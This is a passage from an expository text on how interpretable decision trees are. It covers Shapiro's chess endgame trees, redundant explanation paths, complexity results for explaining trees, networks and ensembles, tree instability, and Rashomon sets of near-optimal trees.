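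The trees are also easier to follow because all nine are linear, meaning that at most one branch from each test leads to another test. A reader halfway down only has to remember that no earlier test has settled the answer. Shapiro concluded that people can process linear trees with no more than about seven tests, and Michie used these findings to specify a rule language, CDL-1, that allowed only simple rules. The limit of seven variables worked here, but Shapiro chose it before he built the trees and did not try longer ones on readers, so he did not measure how many tests people can follow.

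### Reading the trees in practice

The best evidence that someone could use the structured trees comes from how Shapiro corrected them. The experts supplied 364 examples in four stages. The trees were wrong on 1,918 positions after the first 101 examples, and on 15 after all 364. A complete table of answers became available only after that. With the help of the English comments that the program printed for each step, Shapiro corrected all 15 errors in under two hours. Once the trees were correct, 61 well-chosen examples were enough to reproduce them. He had built the trees himself, so we can't tell from this how a newcomer would have managed.

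Even these trees sometimes produced odd explanations. The experts had supplied a test for checkmate, but ID3 left it out of the top tree because other tests already classified checkmated positions correctly. For one such position, the tree's explanation of why White doesn't win is that the white king is on the promotion square, whereas any player would say that it's checkmate. Shapiro thought it vital that the trees classify positions for the right reasons and proposed letting experts require certain tests. The omission is a small example of the mismatch Burrell described, since nothing in ID3 favored the test that a player would mention.

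Shapiro also translated the trees into an English manual, which he thought could be useful for teaching. It contains a mistake that a few students with a chessboard would probably have noticed, which shows why such a text needs testing on readers. One rule concerns whether Black can soon attack the promotion square. In the tree, any one of four conditions is enough, provided the black king isn't in the rook's way. The manual joins the conditions with "and", so it requires the black king to be both on the a-file and on the eighth rank. The tree gives the answer yes for 27,677 positions, but the manual's rule would give it for hardly any.

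### What the structure was worth

Shapiro tried to measure how much the experts' division of the problem had contributed, using the same entropy formula that ID3 uses to choose tests. Since White wins 62% of the positions, the uncertainty about a position before applying any rule is

−(0.619 · log₂ 0.619) − (0.381 · log₂ 0.381) = 0.959 bits

A perfect rule would remove all 0.959 bits of uncertainty about whether a position is won. Shapiro kept the 61 examples, discarded the division into nine problems, and used ID3 to grow 66 trees from the examples alone. These trees were right on 72.1% of positions on average, compared with 62% for always answering "won", and they removed 0.151 bits of uncertainty. He credited the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84% of the total, to the division into nine problems.

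The 84% figure depends heavily on which tree is used for comparison. The best of the 66 trees removed 0.410 bits, which would reduce the structure's share to 57%. With 175 examples instead of 61, an unstructured tree removes all the uncertainty, and the share falls to zero. Shapiro also acknowledged that ID3 might have done worse partly because it had to choose among all 36 variables at once. The 84% therefore estimates how much the structure helped ID3 learn from few examples, not how much it helped anyone read the result.

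### A more compact notation

In 1995, Gaines argued that the tree notation caused the trouble and that a learning program could work without the experts' division of the problem. He proposed a graph of rules with exceptions, called an exception directed acyclic graph (EDAG). It starts with a default answer, lists the conditions that overturn it, and may list exceptions to those exceptions.

Gaines first showed the difference on one of Quinlan's problems, an ending of rook against knight with 647 cases. ID3's tree has 11 tests and 20 leaves. In the graph, the game is safe by default, which covers 613 cases. The other 34 are lost. In all of them, the black king, the knight and the rook stand in line, the rook bears on both of the others, and two either-or conditions about distance hold. A tree has no compact way to express an either-or condition, so it repeats the later tests under several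 branches. For instance, the distance from king to rook appears three times in ID3's tree.

Gaines then gave his program, Induct, the 3,196 combinations from Shapiro's ending without the experts' division into nine problems. It produced a correct graph about as simple as the one he had made using that division, with much the same main rules. Induct grouped nearly the same conditions for a delayed skewer as the experts had. It added the condition that the white king is not in check, which Gaines thought the experts had probably intended. The two graphs differed mainly in how they handled 53 rare cases.

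Gaines concluded that the experts' knowledge was mostly in the variables they had supplied. Shapiro had similarly said that he did not know how he would have attempted an unstructured solution without the structured one, because dividing the problem had produced the 36 variables. Induct therefore learned from data that already contained much of the experts' analysis.

Much complexity is also hidden in the variables, which Räz warned can happen with prepared variables. Their code averages about fifteen statements. One variable, described as "a very simple pattern applies", covers a stalemate, a delayed skewer and a perpetual check. Shapiro printed its code to show how hard such patterns can be to understand. In the simpler pawn ending, he had altered variables to fix individual errors and found the results cumbersome and opaque, even though the trees above them were linear.

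Helpful variables don't guarantee a readable tree either. Michie described a task in which a program receives the coordinates of two kings and a rook and must learn to tell whether the position is illegal. Trees given only the six coordinates were right about 67% of the time, no better than always guessing "legal". After Michie and a colleague added the 15 differences between pairs of coordinates, accuracy rose to about 98%. But the trees were still large and hard to understand, with 40 to 50 nodes, even though the rule itself can be stated in a few lines. A position is illegal if the kings are adjacent, if two pieces share a square, or if the rook attacks the black king along a line that the white king doesn't block.

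Gaines did not give his graph to chess players, so his claim that people can understand it rests on its size and its resemblance to the experts' solution. Michie thought the method was promising but at an early stage of assessment. An earlier attempt to find the structure with less expert effort, using a program called Duce, produced a far less compact result. According to Gaines, Duce divided the same ending into 13 problems with 553 rules while working under manual control.

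This one ending shows that a tree can be correct, fairly small and made of meaningful tests, yet still not be understandable. It can't show how often the remedy will work. Every position in the ending has a definite answer, the data contain no noise, and players have had centuries to name what matters. A bank trying to predict which borrowers will default has none of these advantages. The judgements of readability also came from the people who built the trees and the experts they consulted. Michie reported that endgame specialists who questioned Shapiro's system felt they had met a mind that understood the ending better than they did, but their impression doesn't show that they could now classify positions better themselves.

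### Whether the reader improves

Michie later turned this into a criterion for machine learning, and in 1988 he distinguished three standards. A learner meets the weak standard if its performance improves with data, and the strong standard if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the "ultra-strong" standard if people can also use what it states, so that someone who has studied the rule does better than someone who has studied only the examples.

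Stephen Muggleton, who had worked with Shapiro at Edinburgh and written the compiler for CDL-1, tested this standard with colleagues thirty years later in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They used inductive logic programming, a method that learns rules about relations between things, such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y". Participants could not work out the target relation from a set of examples, but they could apply it correctly when given the rule that the program Metagol had learned from examples. Measured by participants' performance, Metagol met Michie's standard, at least for this relation.

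The rules were short logic programs, so the result does not carry over directly to a tree with 82 nodes. Another experiment in the same work is closer to Shapiro's problem. Programs that learn such rules can invent intermediate concepts to shorten them, but can't give those concepts meaningful names. Muggleton and colleagues found that people's understanding depended on how complex a rule was and whether it contained these unnamed concepts. Shapiro's experts had supplied names like "double attack" themselves, but the groups of conditions in the graph that Induct learned directly had no names.

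## What can be proved about explaining trees and networks

The chess study relied on people's judgements, but part of the question can be settled by logic alone. A tree's answer is usually explained by listing the tests on the case's path through the tree. A computer can work out whether all of those tests matter to the answer, and often some don't.

Even the umbrella tree has this problem. One path to "don't use" contains three facts: it is wet, the person isn't sheltered, and the person is already soaked. The first two are reasons to use an umbrella. The third is enough by itself, because the tree's answer is "don't use" for anyone who is soaked.

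### Sufficient sets

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, made this idea exact. Take a model f and a case v that gets the answer c. A set S of input variables is a sufficient set for this case if

for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

A set S of variables is sufficient for a case if their values in that case guarantee the answer, whatever the other variables are. The variables on a case's path through a tree always form a sufficient set. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one variable breaks the guarantee. Testing single removals is enough because adding variables to a sufficient set never breaks the guarantee, so if a smaller part of S were sufficient, S without some single variable would be sufficient too.

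A path is redundant if its variables form a sufficient set that isn't minimal. The path for the soaked person above has three variables, and the minimal set has one.

A case can have several minimal sufficient sets. If it is dry and the person is sheltered and soaked, each of these three facts alone guarantees "don't use". For a measured quantity such as age, the guarantee can cover the whole range that the path allows, for example "25 or younger", which is more useful than one exact value.

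### Why a better learner can't always avoid redundant paths

Consider a rule with four yes-or-no variables a, b, c and d, which gives the answer "yes" if at least one of them is true. Any tree that gets all 16 cases right has to test one of the variables first. If that variable is true, the answer is "yes". If it is false, the rest of the tree has to apply the same rule to the remaining three variables, so it must test one of those, and so on. Apart from the order of the variables, and unless it wastes tests, the tree must look like this:

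```
a?
   true:   yes
   false:  b?
              true:   yes
              false:  c?
                         true:   yes
                         false:  d?
                                    true:   yes
                                    false:  no
```

If only d is true, the case goes through all four tests, although d alone guarantees the answer. Changing the order of the tests only changes which variable this happens to. The same argument shows that with m variables, every exact tree has a path of m tests where one variable would be enough. The tree above is already the smallest exact tree, so searching for a smaller one doesn't help.

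This happens because a tree sends each case down exactly one path, so any two paths must require different values of at least one variable. The rule has four possible reasons for "yes", and several can hold at once, so the tree keeps its paths separate by adding to each reason the condition that all the earlier ones failed.

Some trees have no redundant paths. In Quinlan's tree for Saturday mornings, for example, each of the five paths needs all its tests. But Izza and colleagues proved that this happens only when the paths amount to a set of minimal rules that never overlap, and they argue that few functions can be written that way. In an earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) used a commercial program to grow a tree from PlayTennis, a practice data set with the same variables as the Saturday mornings. That tree tests humidity before outlook,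 so the path for a humid, overcast day includes the humidity, although an overcast sky is enough for the answer.

### A published tree and how to shorten its paths

Izza and colleagues took one of their examples from the published results of OSDT, a learner that searches for the best small tree as a whole instead of choosing one split at a time. The tree has 15 nodes and classifies tic-tac-toe boards by whether X has won, with 83% accuracy.

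```
X in the centre?
   yes:  won
   no:   X in top left?
            yes:  X in bottom left?
                     yes:  won
                     no:   X in top right?
                              yes:  won
                              no:   not won
            no:   X in bottom right?
                     no:   not won
                     yes:  X in bottom left?
                              yes:  won
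                              no:   X in top right?

yes:  won

no:   not won
```

Suppose that, of these five squares, X holds only the bottom right and the top right. The case goes through five tests and ends at "won". The answer is "won" for all eight possible combinations of the other three squares, so the two corners on the right are sufficient.

A computer can find such a set by trying to drop the path's variables one at a time. It lets one variable take any value and checks whether a case could now reach a leaf with a different answer. If so, it puts the variable back. Otherwise, it leaves the variable out.

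In this example, three leaves have the answer "not won". The case would reach the first if X didn't hold the bottom right, and the second if X didn't hold the top right. It would reach the third only if X held the top left and didn't hold the top right. The computer can let the centre, the top left and the bottom left all vary, and the case still can't reach any of these leaves. If either right-hand corner could also vary, the case could reach at least one of them, so both corners stay in the set.

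Each check takes at most one pass through the tree, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of variables. This is polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Applying the procedure to all eight paths gives the following sets:

| Answer | Tests on the path | Squares that suffice |
|---|---|---|
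| Won | 1 | Centre |
| Won | 3 | Top left, bottom left |
| Won | 4 | Top left, top right |
| Won | 4 | Bottom right, bottom left |
| Won | 5 | Bottom right, top right |
| Not won | 3 | Centre, top left, bottom right |
| Not won | 4 | Centre, bottom left, top right |
| Not won | 5 | Centre, bottom left, top right |

Six of the eight paths are redundant. The shortened paths also show that the tree predicts a win if X holds the centre or two neighbouring corners, a rule that is hard to see in the tree itself. As in Gaines's chess example, the either-or condition makes the tree repeat tests in separate branches.

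The procedure finds a minimal set but not necessarily the smallest one. If X holds the centre and both right-hand corners, the centre alone is sufficient. But a computer that starts with all five squares and drops the centre first ends up with the two corners.

### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications. In each tree, between 11% and 80% of the paths are redundant. The opening example of the book that introduced CART has four paths, two of them redundant. The 24 trees are not a random sample, but many people learned from them that trees are easy to read.

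The researchers also trained trees on 67 public data sets with two learners, the commercial program IAI and the academic program ITI. IAI's makers advertise it as interpretable, and it also produced the PlayTennis tree. The researchers limited IAI's trees to six tests per path.

| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible cases on redundant paths, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
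| Possible cases on redundant paths, highest | 89% | 98% |

On average, most possible cases follow paths through these trees that contain no unneeded variables. Izza and colleagues conclude from the highest figures that the trees can't give a succinct explanation for the vast majority of cases, but those figures come from the worst data sets. Removing unneeded variables also shortened the explanations from the shallow IAI trees only modestly. For the data sets whose results appear in full, the average share of unneeded variables on a redundant path was between 17% and 45%, or one to three tests out of six.

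Learners that search for the best small tree still produce redundant paths. In four published trees from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. The trees have only five to nine paths each, so these percentages come from just 18 redundant paths in total. A later comparison, *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), found unneeded conditions in every kind of tree it tested, though fewer in trees from IAI than in trees from scikit-learn, a widely used free library.

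The biggest savings came from deep trees. On a data set about thyroid disease, one path had 40 tests, but five or six variables were sufficient, which leaves up to seven unneeded tests for each variable needed. Some of this gap probably comes from repeated tests of the same variable with different thresholds, which are common in ITI's deeper trees. On fars, a data set about fatal road accidents, the tree had 9,969 nodes, and one path of 42 tests shrank to between 10 and 14 variables, depending on which minimal set the computer found. Even the shortest of these is well above the four or so items that people can hold in mind. (Why trees grow this large is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

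### Whether redundant tests make a tree hard to understand

Izza and colleagues (2020) explicitly measure interpretability by brevity. By that definition, many trees are less interpretable than people think. But the tests on a redundant path still guarantee the model's answer, and anyone who works through them will reach it. Redundancy also doesn't make the tree less simulatable, in Lipton's sense, because a person following it has to go through the early tests to find out which branch to take.

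Shapiro's top-level chess tree is a good example of a redundant tree that isn't opaque. It has five tests in a row, and four of its six paths are redundant. If a position has a good delayed skewer threat and White can't safely capture the rook, it goes through all five tests, although those two facts are enough to guarantee that White doesn't win. Yet Shapiro valued this form of tree for being easy to follow.

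The chess tree also shows a limit of the definition, which considers every combination of values, including impossible ones. When White is in stalemate, the minimal set again includes the fact that White can't safely capture the rook. But a player in stalemate has no legal moves, so the stalemate already rules out the capture. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method that can exclude impossible combinations if someone lists them.

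Redundancy does more harm when someone takes the path as a list of reasons. In the tic-tac-toe example, the path suggests that X won partly because it didn't hold the centre, but the tree would also have answered "won" if X had held it. A published tree for predicting whether people will reoffend has a similar path, which tests prior offences, age and juvenile crimes, although the juvenile crimes make no difference to the answer on that path. A defendant who read it would reasonably think that the juvenile crimes mattered, and might spend effort contesting that part of the record.

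Removing the redundancy is fast. It took 0.06 seconds per tree on average for IAI, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree, and 0.29 seconds for ITI. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees are useful because a computer can explain their answers efficiently, rather than because their paths are already good explanations. This seems right, and it is a much milder criticism than the claim that trees aren't interpretable.

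McTavish, Boner and colleagues, including Rudin, who build optimal trees, have since taken up this point in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025). They convert a whole tree into a list of alternative conditions and simplify the list until nothing in it is redundant. For the tic-tac-toe tree, the list for "won" would contain the centre and the four pairs of neighbouring corners. Simplifying such a list can take very long in principle, but it is practical for small trees.

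McTavish and colleagues were mainly concerned that different trees can compute the same function. To test whether a and b are both true, a tree can start with either one, and a reader may wrongly take the first test to be the more important. If the value of a is missing and b is false, a tree that starts with a cannot give an answer, although the answer must be "no". On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, they collected every tree that scored nearly as well as the best one. These trees, about 12,800 in all, computed only about 2,100 different functions. Many of the extra trees contained trivial redundancies, but about 3,900 trees remained after the researchers set those aside.

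Reducing the number of variables in an explanation is also different from reducing the number of steps. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) describes a learner that limits how many steps a case goes through but does not guarantee that all of them are needed.

### The cost of explaining different kinds of model

Sufficient sets make sense for any model that gives answers, so they also offer a way to compare trees with networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed calling one kind of model more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about it. They considered models with yes-or-no variables and asked how the work grows with the size of the model in the worst case. For a rejected loan application, their four questions would be:

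- What is the smallest number of changes to the application that would get it accepted?
- Do these particular facts guarantee the rejection?
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it?
- If these facts stay fixed and everything else varies, how many of the possible applications would the model accept?

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
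| Fewest changes | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient set | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting accepted cases | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Only the polynomial problems have known methods that stay reasonably fast on every large model. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known way of finding one can take exponentially long. For a coNP-complete problem, one counterexample quickly disproves a claim, but confirming that there are none can take exponentially long. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution can take exponentially long. Solving a #P-complete problem means counting the solutions, which researchers believe is harder still.

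Networks are harder than trees on all four questions, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that the complexity classes involved differ. They are harder because networks can compute any logical formula. Many networks use units that compute relu(s), which is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 0 or 1, a unit can compute "not x" as relu(1 − x) and "x and y" as relu(x + y − 1), and any formula can be built from these two operations. A method that quickly answered one of the four questions for every network would therefore also quickly solve every hard logic puzzle of the corresponding kind.

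Trees do worse than linear classifiers when a computer has to find the smallest sufficient set. For a linear classifier, the computer can rank the variables by how much each supports the answer, then keep adding the strongest to the set until the rest can't change the answer. Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever 3a + 2b + c + d − 4 is at least 0, and all four variables are 1. If only a stays fixed, the sum could fall to 3 − 4 = −1. If a and b stay fixed, it can't fall below 5 − 4 = 1, so {a, b} is a smallest sufficient set. A tree's variables can't be ranked this way because, as Räz noted, a variable's effect depends on the branch.

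The combinations that lead to a given answer are easier to count in a tree than in a linear classifier or a network. In the tic-tac-toe tree, the centre test alone classifies 16 of the 32 combinations as "won". The other four paths to "won" have three, four, four and five tests, so they cover 4, 2, 2 and 1 combinations. The total is 25, and the same addition works for a tree of any size. In a linear classifier, many different combinations of weights can reach the threshold, and no known fast method always counts them exactly. A computer can still approximate the number efficiently, but under standard assumptions it can't do so for every network.

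Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks, which required a finer scale of difficulty. They showed that finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have limited precision and a standard conjecture about that scale is true.

### Tree ensembles and looser guarantees

Many of the tree models people use in practice are ensembles. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, applied the same approach to ensembles and found that they are much harder to explain than single trees. Checking a sufficient set takes polynomial time for a single tree but is coNP-complete for an ensemble, and finding the smallest one goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These are the same complexity classes as for neural networks, which agrees with the F that Breiman gave random forests for interpretability.

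Making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty, but using fewer of them helps. Each case reaches one leaf in every tree, so a computer can answer most of the questions by going through the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 20 leaves each have at most 20³ = 8,000 combinations, while a hundred such trees could have 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter. That makes explanations easier to compute, but a person who has to read the trees might well prefer the shallow ones.

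Linear models lose their advantage much sooner. With just two of them voting together, checking a sufficient set is already coNP-complete, because the pair can encode the problem of whether some numbers in a given list add up to an exact target. A combined model can therefore be hard to explain even when each of its parts is simple enough to understand separately.

Explanations may be shorter if the chosen facts only have to lead to the answer in, say, 95% of cases instead of all of them. But *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), which reviews the results since 2020, notes that this makes the problem harder. Even finding a minimal set, rather than the smallest one, becomes NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for a single tree. This is because adding a fact can now weaken the guarantee. Take the rule "a or b", and a case where a is false and b is true, so the answer is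 "yes". With nothing fixed, three of the four combinations, or 75%, give "yes". Fixing a as false lowers this to 50%. Dropping variables one at a time is no longer reliable, because a set may fail after losing one variable and succeed again after losing another.

Researchers are extending these comparisons to other models that people consider readable. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) covers lists and sets of if-then rules as well as trees, partly because the EU's AI Act and other regulations now require explanations of automated decisions.

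### What worst-case results leave open

A result of this kind means that some models of a given type are hard to explain, but a particular model may not be one of them. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) warns against inferring the second from the first. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as scheduling and transport, can take exponentially long in theory but hardly ever does in practice. Programs that solve logic puzzles have also improved enormously, although the puzzles are NP-complete. Small models are easy in any case. A computer can check every claim about the umbrella network by trying all the inputs, but for a network with 40 yes-or-no inputs left free, this would take about a trillion trials.

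Barceló and colleagues were also careful not to claim to have measured human understanding, and their results sometimes favor models that are hard for people to understand. Linear classifiers do well on three of their four questions, and Burrell's spam filter is a linear classifier. A computer could quickly find the smallest sufficient set for the fraudulent email, but the set might contain hundreds of words that the email doesn't include. Adding some of those words would lower the score, so the guarantee holds only if they stay absent.

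## How large and how unstable trees learned from real data are

The tree for fatal road accidents had 9,969 nodes, far more than anyone will read. It may be that large because road accidents are complicated, but a tree can also become large when the rule behind the data is simple, or when the learner keeps adding tests that don't improve its predictions.

### Simple rules that need large trees

Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one variable with a threshold. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income x₁ is larger than their debt x₂, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The boundary of this rule is the diagonal of a square. Each test can only split the square along a vertical or horizontal line, so a tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

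The tree can divide the square into k vertical strips of equal width and cut each strip once, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. This takes 2k leaves. The tree is then wrong on two small triangles in each strip. Their short sides are 1/(2k) long, so each has an area of 1/(8k²). If applicants are equally common everywhere in the square, the total error is

k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

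A tree needs 25 strips and 50 leaves to reach an error of 1%, and 500 leaves to reach 0.1%. A linear rule makes no errors and needs only one inequality. The tree's path for a single applicant is still short, since five tests can find the right strip out of 25 and a sixth gives the answer. But someone reading the whole tree would have to notice that the thresholds rise together to see that the rule just compares income with debts.

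A better learner can't fix this, because even a perfect one may need an arbitrarily large tree for simple data if each test uses one variable, as Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*. Their learner can combine several variables in one test. On 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each, it reached 97.2% accuracy with an average of 1.3 tests in the whole tree, while an ordinary tree reached 93.5% with 13. But each test in the smaller tree is harder to understand, because the reader has to make sense of a weighted sum instead of a threshold on one variable. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) reports a similar result for curved boundaries, using artificial data with a known true rule. Trees with one-variable tests were much larger and less accurate, even when the learner searched for the best tree of a given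 depth.

With yes-or-no variables, trees become large mainly because they repeat the same tests, as in the chess and tic-tac-toe examples. *Exploring the Decision Forest*, a study that built every tree consistent with small training sets, uses the rule "(X and Y and Z) or (A and B)". The smallest correct tree has eight tests. It tests A and then B, and if either is false, it tests X, Y and Z. Those three tests therefore appear twice, once for when A is false and once for when B is false. If "or (C and D)" is added to the rule, a tree built in the same way has 18 tests.

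The worst case is parity, which is true when an odd number of the variables are true. A person can work it out by counting, but a tree has to test every variable on every path, because changing any one of them changes the answer. With five variables, that takes 31 tests and 32 leaves. Information gain also doesn't help ID3 choose which variable to test first. Exactly half of the cases where the first variable is true have an odd total, so testing it gains 0 bits, and the same holds for every other variable until only one is left.

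### More data, larger trees

Pruning should at least remove tests that only fit noise. In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, Oates and Jensen (1997) checked how well it does this, using C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, with 19 data sets and five pruning methods. For each data set, they grew trees on 5% of the training cases, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. They noted where accuracy stopped improving and examined how tree size changed after that point.

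With C4.5's default pruning, accuracy levelled off before all the data had been used on 16 of the 19 data sets. On all 16, tree size kept increasing roughly linearly with the number of cases. When Oates and Jensen discarded the surplus cases at random, the trees were 38% smaller on average. The smaller trees were more accurate on eight data sets and less accurate on the other eight, with an average loss of less than 0.2 percentage points.

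If pruning wrongly keeps a fixed share of useless tests, we would expect tree size to grow linearly with the amount of data. A larger data set gives the learner more groups to split, so it considers more useless tests. If pruning keeps one in twenty, a learner that considers 100 useless tests will keep about five, and one that considers 1,000 will keep about 50.

How much the trees grow depends on the pruning method, though. On the data set Oates and Jensen use as an illustration, the trees kept growing nearly linearly under three of the five methods. They also contrast their results with Catlett (1991), who found that on extremely large data sets the bigger trees were also more accurate. Extra tests can therefore be useful, but a reader can't tell from the tree which ones are.

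A tree can also be simpler in use than its number of leaves suggests. *Generalization in decision trees and DNF* makes this point about trees that send most cases to a few leaves. If a tree has 500 leaves but 95% of patients reach the same five, a doctor can learn how the tree handles most patients by studying those five. An auditor looking for rare mistakes would still have to read the rest.

### A different tree from nearly the same data

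Quinlan's fourteen Saturday mornings show how little it takes to change a tree. Outlook had the largest gain, so it went at the top. Two of the mornings were both overcast and humid, and both were suitable for the activity. Removing either one changes the gains as follows:

| Training set | Gain from outlook | Gain from humidity |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 mornings | 0.246 | 0.151 |
| Without one overcast, humid morning | 0.214 | 0.219 |

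The learner now tests humidity first. It then has to test outlook and wind on both sides of the humidity test, so the tree grows from three tests and five leaves to five tests and eight leaves. The two trees still give the same answer for every possible morning, so only the apparent importance of outlook has changed.

On real data the predictions usually change too, though the accuracy may not. Breiman wrote that when he removed a random 2–3% of the training cases, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases. He gave no figures for trees. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Neural networks are therefore unstable too, but instability is more noticeable in trees because people read them.

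*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) examines what happens when a hospital retrains a tree on data from more patients. In its example, the tree predicts whether sarcoma, a kind of cancer, will return after treatment. With half of the training data, the standard procedure produced a tree four tests deep that used five variables. With all the data, it produced a tree two tests deep that used two variables, so a doctor who had learned the first tree would have had to learn a new one.

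Their remedy is to grow many trees on resampled versions of the old and the enlarged data, then choose a new tree that resembles the old ones on average. In the sarcoma example, the retrained tree kept the same variables, and one threshold moved by about 7% of its range. Across six medical data sets, choosing the most stable candidate instead of the most accurate one reduced the average distance from the old trees by 38%. But it also lowered, from 0.80 to 0.76, the chance that the model would rank a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Both candidates came from the new procedure, so the 38% doesn't measure the improvement over ordinary CART. Even the most stable trees had about 44 nodes on average.

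Trees use some variables more consistently than others when the training data changes. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compares ordinary trees with trees that each summarise a random forest. The ordinary trees always used the two variables that the forest used most and never used the two it used least. Their choice among the remaining variables varied considerably from one training set to the next, whereas the summary trees hardly varied.

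### Reading one tree when thousands fit as well

Many different models can have about the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Because of it, a slight change in the data is enough to make the learner switch from one model to another. For decades, nobody could say how many trees had about the same error. Checking every tree looks hopeless, since even with only 20 yes-or-no variables there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees with at most four tests per path.

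Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list all the good ones. They scored each tree by

score = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where a lower score is better. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. The near-optimal set, or Rashomon set, contains every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. The program builds trees piece by piece. If the finished part of a tree already costs more than the limit, the program discards all the trees that contain that part, which removes most of the possibilities without looking at them individually.

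On a small benchmark called Monk2, about 10⁸ trees scored within 10% of the best. On COMPAS, with a smaller penalty for leaves and a limit of 15%, there were about 10¹². These numbers depend heavily on the penalty and the limit. The settings that gave McTavish and colleagues their 12,800 trees for COMPAS gave about 24,000 for a set of breast tumours and 670 for a survey about shopping coupons. Counting trees that compute the same function only once leaves about 4,700 for the tumours and 55 for the coupons. These last two counts may be inaccurate, because Marques-Silva (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, showed that the underlying method can wrongly decide whether two trees are equivalent unless two constraints hold.

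Looking for alternatives by growing trees on different samples of the data finds only a tiny part of the set. Xin and colleagues tried this on Monk2 with several learners. These found at most about 20,000 different trees, many of them not good enough to belong to the set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) also reports that resampling misses members of the set, even with a learner that finds the best tree for each sample.

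The full count is too low if the variables are too coarse. Programs that list near-optimal trees used to need yes-or-no variables, so researchers replaced measurements such as age with a few fixed thresholds. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, listed near-optimal trees over the original measurements and found that coarse thresholds can hide many good trees and even important variables. Other recent programs aim for speed. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) approximates the set of near-optimal trees, and *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a search that users can stop at any time.

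If a bank uses a tree to make decisions, the tree is the complete rule for those decisions, and the existence of a million alternative trees doesn't make it harder to follow. The alternatives matter when someone reads the tree to learn about the world. In the late 1970s, Breiman grew a large tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and explained it to the state's judges. One test in the tree separated District N, where cases took longer. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

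Breiman told this story to show how readable trees are, and the judge did understand the test. But an equally accurate tree might have tested the type of charge or the number of defendants instead of whether the case was in District N. The judge could reasonably conclude that cases in District N took longer, but the tree was not good evidence that the people who worked there were to blame.

The whole set of near-optimal trees supports firmer conclusions than a single tree does. Xin and colleagues calculated how much each near-optimal tree relied on each variable, and reported the lowest and highest values for each variable. In a survey about coupons for bars, the most important variable in every near-optimal tree was how often people already went to bars. On COMPAS, variables that counted prior offences were very important in some near-optimal trees, but a reader of one such tree couldn't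 assume that they mattered as much in the others.

The near-optimal set also helps explain why small changes in the data matter so much. Xin and colleagues proved that if a share r of the cases is removed, the new best tree was already in the old near-optimal set, as long as ε is at least 2r divided by the old best score. If the best score is 0.25 and 1% of the cases are removed, the minimum ε is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. The new best tree may look nothing like the old one, but its score on the full data was within 8% of the old best score.

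Having so many good trees helps someone who has to choose a model. Shapiro wanted chess experts to be able to insist on certain tests, such as the one for checkmate. With a list of near-optimal trees, a doctor could ask for one that starts with a familiar symptom or avoids an expensive scan, and see how much less accurate it is. A computer can filter the list when it is too long for a person to browse, as it is with 10¹² trees.

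### Adding up a hundred trees

Tree ensembles take advantage of instability. If three trees are each right on 80% of cases and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right on about 90% (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Real trees share many of their mistakes because they learn from the same data, so the gain is smaller. A random forest reduces this overlap by growing each tree on a different sample of the data and allowing only a few randomly chosen variables at each test.

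Breiman compared forests with single CART trees on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on all of them. For images of letters, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4%, and for handwritten digits from 17.1% to 6.2%. For diabetes, it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

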